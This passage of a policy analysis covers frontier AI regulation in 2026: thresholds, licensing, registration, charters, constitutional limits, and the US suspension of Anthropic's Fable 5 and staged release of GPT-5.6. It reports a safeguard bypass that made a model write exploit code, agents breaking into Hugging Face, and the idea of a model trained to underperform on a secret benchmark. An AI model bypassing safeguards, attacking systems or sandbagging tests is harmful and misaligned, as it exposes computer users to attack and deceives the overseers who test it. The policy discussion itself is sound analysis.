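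New York's fuller duties originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The state also counted some cheaper models that had learned from a larger one, if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. In March 2026 it replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

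In Congress, the June 2026 discussion draft of the FRONTIER Act set a revenue condition of $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, cut this to $50 million and added a condition of $1 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months. This covers a company that spends heavily before it sells much, which a high revenue test would miss. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of danger.

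*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also uses spending as a criterion. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

| Rule | Status | Compute condition | Money condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, September 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500m gross revenue last year, for the fuller duties |
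| New York's RAISE Act | Law, amended March 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as California |
| Illinois's act | Law, July 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as California |
| EU AI Act, in the European Commission's guidelines | Law, with duties from August 2025 | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill, July 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI development spending over 36 months |
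| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill, July 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $5bn revenue and at least $10bn AI development spending over 36 months |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100m training spending in the past year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Proposal, 2025 | None | More than $1bn AI research spending last year, or planned for this year |

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer $1 billion only as an illustration. The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, but developers can contest this. Its threshold for treating a model as general-purpose is much lower, at 10^23 FLOP. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act leave out narrow models too, because they apply only to foundation models. A weather model would fall outside all of them, however much compute it used.

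### Four invented firms

The differences between these rules are easiest to see in firms near the thresholds. Suppose all four firms below work on general-purpose models, and that research spending includes training spending.

- Firm A sells AI products. Its one large training run took 2×10^26 FLOP. It spends $300 million a year on training and $600 million on research, and its revenue is $2 billion.
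- Firm B is a research-heavy developer. Its largest run took 5×10^25 FLOP, it spends $1.5 billion a year on research, and its revenue is $800 million.
- Firm C spent $3 million fine-tuning an open-weight model that somebody else had trained with 5×10^25 FLOP.
- Firm D is a trading firm that uses its own model to trade. Its one run took 3×10^26 FLOP. It spends $200 million a year on training and $400 million on research, and it earns nothing from selling AI.

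| Trigger | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| More than 10^26 FLOP and $500m of AI revenue | Yes | No | No | No |
| State laws, fuller duties | Yes | No | No | If total revenue exceeds $500m |
| EU presumption, more than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | If it places the model on the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | After 20 months of spending | No | No | After 30 months of spending |
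| ARI's blueprint | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| More than $1bn research spending | No | Yes | No | No |

A 10^26 compute threshold alone would cover A and D, and also requiring $500 million in AI revenue would leave only A. The state laws would probably still cover D, because they count all gross revenue, and a trading firm that can afford $400 million a year for AI research is likely to earn more than $500 million. New York's law also applies to models that only operate in the state, so keeping its model private would not exempt D.

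The entries for the FRONTIER Act are based on its three-year window. At $600 million a year, A would reach $1 billion after 20 months. D would take 30 months, and would also need more than $50 million of revenue from any source.

The $1 billion research rule catches only B, which every American law and bill in the table misses. B may well be the most capable of the four, since it could be spending its money on better algorithms or on models that use more compute when they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan have this kind of company in mind when they criticise compute thresholds. But their sample threshold misses D, even though one of their examples of a risk that model rules handle badly is a developer using a powerful model to make money on financial markets.

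Hardly any of the rules would cover C. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A third is about 1.7×10^25 FLOP here, and at the price A pays for compute, $3 million buys roughly 2×10^24, about an eighth of that. The state laws count the compute from both the original run and the fine-tuning, but the total would still be far below 10^26 FLOP.

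A law could cover A, B and D together by applying to any developer with either a training run above 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion of research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention combinations of this kind. The state laws, the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint all join their conditions with "and", which narrows their coverage. Their drafters wanted to spare small companies, and every extra company also takes up the time of a regulator with few technical staff. But "or" seems the better design, because B and D are not small and two high thresholds would still exclude start-ups.

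### Evading a company-based trigger

A company could divide its research among several legal entities so that none of them spends enough to trigger the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in other fields. Courts can look past a sham company to its owners, combine several bankrupt companies into one estate, or treat closely integrated businesses as a single employer. Banking regulators look for common control. There are also few frontier developers, so an artificial split would be easy to notice.

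The state laws already include some of this protection. All three add up the revenue of affiliates. New York's and Illinois's also define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so two separate firms that shared a training run could count as one developer. The FRONTIER Act has a weaker definition of affiliates, as entities that control one another through an intermediary. Read literally, that might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error that Congress could fix with a one-line amendment.

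Deciding what counts as AI research looks harder than spotting a sham subsidiary. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers work on models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company like Google would have to separate such work from the rest of its research, so classifying expenses would raise the same dispute as classifying compute. The FRONTIER Act helps a little by counting development spending however a company records it in its accounts.

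Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect company thresholds to need updating less often than model thresholds, because companies change more slowly than models. Recent spending makes this doubtful. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, and a research budget growing at that rate would go from $100 million to $1 billion in about 20 months.

### Dangerous abilities outside the largest companies

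All these triggers are based on the assumption that the worst dangers stay with a few rich companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that this may not last. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, overseeing the largest developers would not be enough. They say they have no very good answer to this, but they consider three partial ones. Governments could write a separate company-based law if only a manageable number of firms had the dangerous models. They could restrict who may possess or use such models, but this would seriously limit personal liberty, and it is doubtful that it would work unless other countries did the same. Or they could spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

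They reply that oversight of the largest developers would still be necessary, because new kinds of risk would tend to appear there first. This is plausible, but on this reasoning oversight serves mainly as a source of early warning. Open-weight models follow hosted ones so closely that, after a covered developer reported a dangerous new ability, the government might have only months to prepare before anyone with enough chips could run a model with a similar ability.

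SB 53 includes a formal finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. ARI wants the regulator to eventually replace the compute threshold with a workable definition based on capabilities, with help from CAISI, the US government's testing office. Government testing would reduce developers' incentive to avoid testing their models' capabilities, since they would no longer be the only ones doing it.

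The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover smaller developers, even if their models became dangerous. The European Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, although it would first have to know that the model was dangerous.

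## Licences and charters for AI companies and models

California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier developers to publish information about how they manage risk, but developers do not need permission from those states to train or release a model. A licensing law would require them to get it. A licence is official permission that the government can refuse or withdraw, and doing the licensed activity without one is illegal. Several weaker instruments have similar names, and they differ in what information the government gets and what it can forbid.

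| Instrument | What the company does | What the state learns | What the state can forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Reports an event, such as a planned training run | That the event is coming, and perhaps its size | Nothing, though it can punish silence |
| Registration | Enters itself or its product on an official list | Who is operating, plus whatever the form asks | Operating while off the list |
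| Certification | Gets a qualified body to confirm that it meets a standard | That the body was satisfied at the time | Nothing, unless a law makes the certificate compulsory |
| Ordinary corporate charter | Files papers that bring the company into legal existence | The company's name and who answers for it | Very little |
| Licence | Applies, submits evidence and waits | The evidence, plus any reports that the licence requires | The activity itself |

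Under the EU's notification rule, a developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU's compute threshold. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company or product be known to a government agency before lawfully taking part in a jurisdiction. An April 2025 version of California bill SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify that developers had exercised heightened care.

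Official names are a poor guide to how a scheme works. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides and the Federal Aviation Administration "certifies" aircraft designs, but both work as licences because the manufacturer has to wait for the agency's approval. American states grant ordinary corporate charters almost automatically, whereas a bank's charter is also its permission to do banking.

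A government could begin with a weaker requirement and strengthen it over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first tell the government about planned frontier training runs. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval, as rocket launches do. Developers already assess risk before a frontier training run, so sharing the assessment should add little work. Waiting for a decision could be much more expensive. Anthropic spends about $3 billion a month on compute, and a slow regulator could leave part of that compute idle.

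### Product, facility, firm or person

Drug regulators approve individual products. A company takes a compound through laboratory studies and clinical trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results, and monitoring continues after sales begin. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) suggest that AI developers could likewise deal with a regulator at every stage.

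The analogy with drug approval is weak in one important respect, because a drug's formula stays the same after approval, while an AI developer keeps changing the model, its standing instructions and its tools. OpenAI's tests showed how much those instructions and tools can change a model's conduct, so approving the model alone would reveal little about what customers get. An approval of the whole product would go out of date whenever somebody edited the instructions.

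Nuclear licences are tied to a facility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor, a separate licence to run it, and features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher's AI equivalents of these features are isolation from the internet and protection against the theft of weights. This approach suits the break-ins of July and August 2026, since an inspector could have checked before a hacking test whether its environment was really sealed. But a model can move between data centres, while a reactor stays at one site. Anthropic rents its computers from several cloud providers, and an outside contractor built the faulty test environment, so a regulator would have to decide which of these companies should hold the licence.

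A bank needs a regulator's permission to operate, but not to make each loan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks in the United States, reviews a proposed bank's managers, capital and business plan. Its examiners keep visiting after the bank opens.

Lawyers, doctors and securities brokers need individual licences, and Hadfield points out that the state can punish misconduct by threatening to revoke them. The FRONTIER Act would apply this idea to AI oversight by letting a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers themselves could still train and release models without a licence.

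A licence could also cover a single use of a model. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a certificate for one system in one setting, such as a particular tool in a hospital. The system would get scores for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and its lowest score would have to reach a threshold. Taken literally, a higher risk score would help a system pass, so Saparning presumably intends a high score to mean low risk. The certificate would expire, and the regulator could revoke it after an incident or a change in the model. This might work for hospitals, but a general-purpose model has far too many uses to certify each one.

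Licensing the company works best for a product that changes weekly, because the licence covers how the company makes and checks its changes, whichever version is on sale. Nuclear operators may alter a plant without prior approval if the change does not raise the risk of an accident more than minimally, and the FDA can approve in advance a plan for later changes to the AI software in a medical device. An AI regulator could similarly allow routine updates under a procedure it had already examined, and require separate permission for a very large training run or the publication of weights.

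### Licensing as a proposal in 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made one of the most influential early cases for licences. They considered voluntary standards and certification useful groundwork but probably insufficient for frontier models. A supervisory authority could go further by publicly naming and fining offenders, but only after an offence, whereas a licence would let the government act beforehand.

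The main licence Anderljung and colleagues considered was for deployment. A developer would have to show that it met a set of safety standards before widely releasing a frontier model, and keep meeting them afterwards. The group thought this might not be enough, because someone could steal a model before its release, staff might already be using it, or the company might never intend to release it. They therefore also considered a development licence, which could require a company to secure its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

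The Hugging Face incident, which mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, supports the case for a development licence. Licences at the development stage are less common, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions. Most people who possess certain highly dangerous germs and toxins must register with the US government, go through security assessments and admit inspectors.

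Anderljung and colleagues proposed licences only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They thought licences could be excessive for the systems of 2023. They also wanted better tests and expert regulators first, and warned that regulation can strengthen established companies. To keep up with constant changes to systems, they suggested repeating a light risk assessment about every three months and before any large update, but acknowledged that "large" would need a precise definition.

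Congress has not passed a licensing law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the government's release reviews in 2026 already amount to licensing in practice.

### Registration of models and agents

Hadfield argues that the government knows too little about the most advanced AI models. Developers protect them as trade secrets, and outsiders cannot buy one and take it apart as they could a car, so regulators and academics mostly know what the companies choose to tell them. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly therefore proposed a national registry for models just beyond GPT-4, the largest then available. They chose that threshold because it marked the limit of the government's knowledge, and did not claim that danger began there.

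A developer would have to register before offering a model in the country. It would disclose the compute, the number of weights, the amount and sources of training data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to run particular tests or pass any. Only the government would see the filing, and it could penalise fraud or omissions.

Enforcement would rely on commercial customers, who would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. A foreign developer that ignored the registry would lose its lawful business customers, and the government would not have to find every seller itself. Officials could also suspend a registration, for example if another developer discovered a dangerous ability that similar models might share. If customers' software checked a model's status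 with every request, a suspension could take effect almost at once.

Registration that officials can suspend is much like a licence, except that a company can start without waiting for a decision, so officials do not have to declare a model safe. Requiring customers to check the registry does not cover a model that a company keeps for itself. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check the registry. She thought the question could wait because open models were much smaller than GPT-4, but it is now urgent because open models are only months behind hosted ones.

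Hadfield would register AI agents too, for a different reason. If an agent spends several days ordering goods, signing contracts and hiring people without supervision, and then breaks a contract, the other party needs to know whom to sue. Companies already have to file an address where a court can reach them, and Hadfield would require a similar public record linking each agent to a responsible person or business. If legislators let agents own property and face lawsuits in their own names, the registry would also have to record their assets. A government could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules. Registration would help hold someone accountable after a harm, but it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they had no counterparty who would have checked their registration.

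### The National AI Charter Act

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released the most far-reaching American proposal on 1 October 2026. She modelled it on the oversight of national banks. It is still a framework without legislative text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), although Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls it a bill.

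Every AI company would need a federal charter and would have to seek reapproval every ten years. Congress itself would decide on companies worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would decide on smaller ones, supervise all of them and manage federal testing. The main conditions are:

- Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury.
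- Each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board.
- The board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
- High-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release.
- A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.

The framework therefore combines a licence for the firm with a licence for the product. The sworn certifications and the safety officer are the parts most likely to catch what a model test misses, such as a company quietly abolishing a safety procedure. An executive who could be charged with perjury has a strong reason to ask questions before signing. But perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so the OpenAI leaders who did not understand what one of their teams had seen in May could have signed such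 a statement honestly.

Separating infrastructure from models would change the industry much more. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal told an interviewer Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud business and its AI systems. Google and Meta, which develop models and own the data centres that run them, would face a similar choice, as would SpaceXAI's parent company. Chartered companies would also have to stay out of search and social media, so Google and Meta could not keep both their AI models and their original businesses. A ban on cross-equity stakes would presumably cover Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic.

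Jayapal wants the split to protect competition by stopping chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. Its effect on safety is harder to predict. A cloud provider with no stake in a developer might be more willing to cut off its access, but would also know less about what the developer was doing.

Jayapal has not defined "AI company". If the term covered firms that build on somebody else's model, Box and many other software companies would need charters. Congress would also have to judge individual companies, which it has done politically before. In 1832 it voted to renew the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal after a bitter fight over the bank's power.

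The strongest penalty, revoking a company's charter, may be too severe to use often. So many businesses depend on one main AI supplier that officials would hesitate to close a major developer. Officials would have to rely mostly on smaller penalties.

The November elections improved the framework's prospects somewhat. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both totals are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has publicly opposed restrictions on the industry.

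### The case for requiring permission first

Fines, lawsuits and recalls are enough for most products. To justify a licence, its supporters need to show that the harm could be irreversible, that evidence available beforehand would reveal the danger, that an official could judge this evidence, and that refusing the licence would prevent the harm.

Irreversibility is easiest to show for open or stolen weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Mark and Scher add that governments usually regulate after a disaster. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, was founded after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The two argue that such a response might come too late for an AI system that surpassed human intelligence. An opponent can reply that most AI harms are much more ordinary, and that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June.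 The argument therefore supports requiring a licence to publish a very capable model's weights more strongly than requiring one to offer a new chatbot.

Regulators have less complete evidence before licensing an AI model than before approving a drug or a bridge. Hadfield stresses that researchers cannot scientifically predict which abilities a larger model will have. Customers also find new abilities after release by adding tools or compute. Supporters of licensing can answer that a licence need not be a one-time decision, since its holder must keep reporting and the regulator can withdraw it. They can also point to evidence that exists before training, such as a company's security and its plans for testing.

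The most damaging objection is that no agreed test can show whether a model is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, notes that evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even a model's cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. The framework would leave CAISI to develop these methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating. It also does not define "severe risk", on which several of its duties depend. Anderljung and colleagues made much the same complaint about tests in 2023.

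Drug regulators have established methods for choosing which risks to study and for running trials, as Hadfield points out, while testers of AI models are still improvising. An official who refused a licence on the basis of improvised tests would struggle to defend the decision. Granting one could be worse, because the public might take approval as proof of safety.

But an inspector can check much of what a licence could require without a test of this kind, including a company's containment, monitoring and lines of authority. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have failed at least one of these checks before the incidents of 2026. This favours licensing the firm over licensing the model, although that approach would catch negligence and not a model's hidden aims.

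Helen Toner told a reporter, in an article that the advocacy group Encode reposted, that many of the most worrying risks come from companies' internal use of their models. Barriers to release would not affect that use, and would keep outsiders from the newest models for longer. This is a strong objection to a deployment licence, but a much weaker one to a development licence with conditions on internal use.

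Licensing rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. Hadfield's customer checks would deter businesses from using an unlicensed foreign model, but criminals would not check. Officials might also be unwilling to refuse licences. WLRN reports that Trump dismissed the idea of a slower pace of development when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed it in September. A licensing office that answered to him might approve every application, and the companies could then cite its approval.

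### Licences and the American Constitution

The US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are suspicious of any law that requires permission to speak. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the output of language models, so it is unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech. Bartholdi (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that the First Amendment covers AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because companies make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails.

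Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read. They think it probably also protects a model's text when a person uses the model to speak, though the model itself has no right to speak. A later version of their analysis, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, says only that algorithms and outputs may have some protection.

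If courts do find speech involved, a licence becomes a prior restraint, meaning a government barrier that comes before publication. Judges almost always reject an outright ban on publishing. They treat licensing schemes less harshly if the law has four safeguards:

1. clear standards for approval and denial;
2. prompt decisions;
3. access to a court;
4. a duty on the government to justify a denial.

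The lack of an agreed safety test is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because a regulator can hardly set clear standards without a test.

The content of the conditions matters too, because courts are more lenient towards rules that regulate how something is said, regardless of what is said. A requirement to secure weights or isolate a test environment looks like a rule of this kind. A rule about which questions a model may answer restricts particular content, so the government would have to show that it was narrowly drawn and served a compelling interest.

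Mark and Scher think a rule against help with biological weapons could survive a court challenge. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They worry that loss of control might seem too abstract to some judges. So conditions on a company's security and containment are probably the safest in court, and they are also the ones inspectors can best check.

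Registration could also face a legal challenge. Lawfare reports that xAI sued California over AB 2013, which makes developers publish general information about their training data. Hadfield's registry would keep filings confidential, which should make it easier to defend than a duty to publish, but the government would still be compelling companies to disclose information. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, worries more broadly that developers might have to reshape their models whenever a new party takes power. A charter that Congress had to renew would give politicians an obvious way to apply such pressure.

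The major questions doctrine is a separate obstacle, because it requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in 2022 to strike down a federal plan for power stations, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license frontier models, which means licensing would need a new statute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but not enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 order on AI, exists to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict products.

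Even with a statute, Mark and Scher expect slow rulemaking to be the greatest difficulty. A major federal rule can take 90 days of White House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review, a total of 240 days on top of the time needed to write it. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies requires a further approval. Mark and Scher say this takes 208 days, but they leave out the final review, and the steps they list add up to 268. By comparison, Anthropic released two pairs of models between June and September 2026 alone. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from most of these procedures. This would save months but also remove the stage at which smaller companies and outside experts can object to a bad rule.

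The constitutional guarantee of due process mainly affects how the government takes a licence away. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. An AI company could also expect a hearing before losing its licence.

Mark and Scher advise legislators to state exactly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, and to make licences expire unless renewed, so that nobody gains a permanent entitlement. Jayapal's charters follow this pattern, but their ten-year term is very long for this industry. Courts have allowed officials to act first in an emergency and hold the hearing later, as when Chicago seized spoiled food in the early twentieth century. Mark and Scher leave open whether the government would owe compensation to a company that had spent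 heavily on a model it could no longer release.

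## Powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a model

A licensing requirement stops a company from acting until the government agrees. Governments can also let companies build models freely and intervene only when a finished model is about to reach users, or already has. The US government intervened in this way with Anthropic and then OpenAI within two weeks in June 2026, although Congress had passed no law for the purpose.

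Four instruments work in this way:

- Pre-release review means that government testers examine a model before the public can use it. The developer may or may not have to wait for the result.
- Staged access means that the developer offers the model first to a small group, often companies that protect important computer systems, and to everybody else later.
- Suspension means that officials order the developer to stop offering or using a model, either completely or for certain people.
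- A shutdown duty requires the developer to keep the technical means of switching a model off, whether or not anybody ever orders it to.

Suspension depends on the developer's technical capabilities. An order to cut off one group of users works only if the company can tell who belongs to it, and in June Anthropic could not.

### Executive Order 14409

According to The Next Web, an earlier, stronger draft of the policy President Trump adopted would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump cancelled the signing of that draft on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

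He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

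In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. A staged release could therefore delay public release further. The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

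The section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This means only that the section itself creates no such power, though a White House official later cited the clause as ruling out mandatory licensing. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

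### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers and investors, then found prompts that got round Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials. It was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the government's request.

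Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

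The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the letter's most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Such letters are fairly common for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they name particular customers. Just Security found no precedent for one that covered every foreigner in the world.

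Officials had reason to act quickly. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards keep that ability from Fable 5's users. When officials learned of a bypass three days after the release, they could not know how far it went, and attackers might have worked that out first.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models could check it. If the result is right, the suspension kept very little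 from attackers.

Anthropic's broader objection was that no developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass. It had told users so when it released Fable 5, and it had designed its safeguards to keep bypasses narrow or hard to find. It argued that withdrawing models over a single narrow bypass would stop all new releases across the industry.

This points to a real gap, because neither the government nor the industry had an agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four things:

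1. how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
4. how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these. An official who had such a scale on 12 June could have asked for that comparison before sending the letter, since putting the same prompts to a few public models takes only hours.

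The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Press accounts disagree about how long the interruption lasted. Fortune (2026) put it at two weeks, *Fable's Return and Fallout* at three, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* counted 19 days to 30 June. Anthropic's dated timeline shows that the order was in force for 18 days and that the public went without Fable 5 for 19.

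To get there, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its testers, computing power for the tests, and prompt notice of serious bypasses. It said these promises built on nearly two years of cooperation. The executive order had made early access voluntary, but Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse because its best product had just been switched off.

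### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

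OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), 20 partners were to get access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware said Lutnick had also phoned Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval.

OpenAI publicly presented all this as cooperation. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and was limiting the release "at their request". OpenAI objected to the arrangement becoming the long-term default, saying that it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others.

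There were technical grounds for caution, since Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was OpenAI's strongest at cybersecurity. In tests on the code of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below the most serious cyber threshold in its safety framework, but acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

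CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Neither side has explained which result would have delayed the release further.

The delay disrupted customers less than Anthropic's suspension did, because nobody had yet built a business process on GPT-5.6, whereas Fable 5's customers lost a tool they were already using, with almost no warning. It is much better for everyone if officials' doubts about a model arise before its launch.

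### A framework that the public cannot read

The executive order's framework was due on 1 August. The White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the review framework to be published. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that the large companies had read the rules, but that developers of open models had mostly been left out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to the policy analyst Adam Conner. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents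 developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner's last question has practical consequences. Anthropic has said that the UK's AI Security Institute spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, alongside the US government. If the framework restricted such early access, the institute, one of the few capable testers outside Washington, could lose it.

Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable. A developer that knew the questions in a hacking benchmark could train a model to do badly on them, and a published threshold would reveal to foreign intelligence services roughly what the Americans consider dangerous. Neither reason justifies keeping the public from knowing who decides, how long a decision may take, or what a company can do if it disagrees.

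### Whether this is licensing

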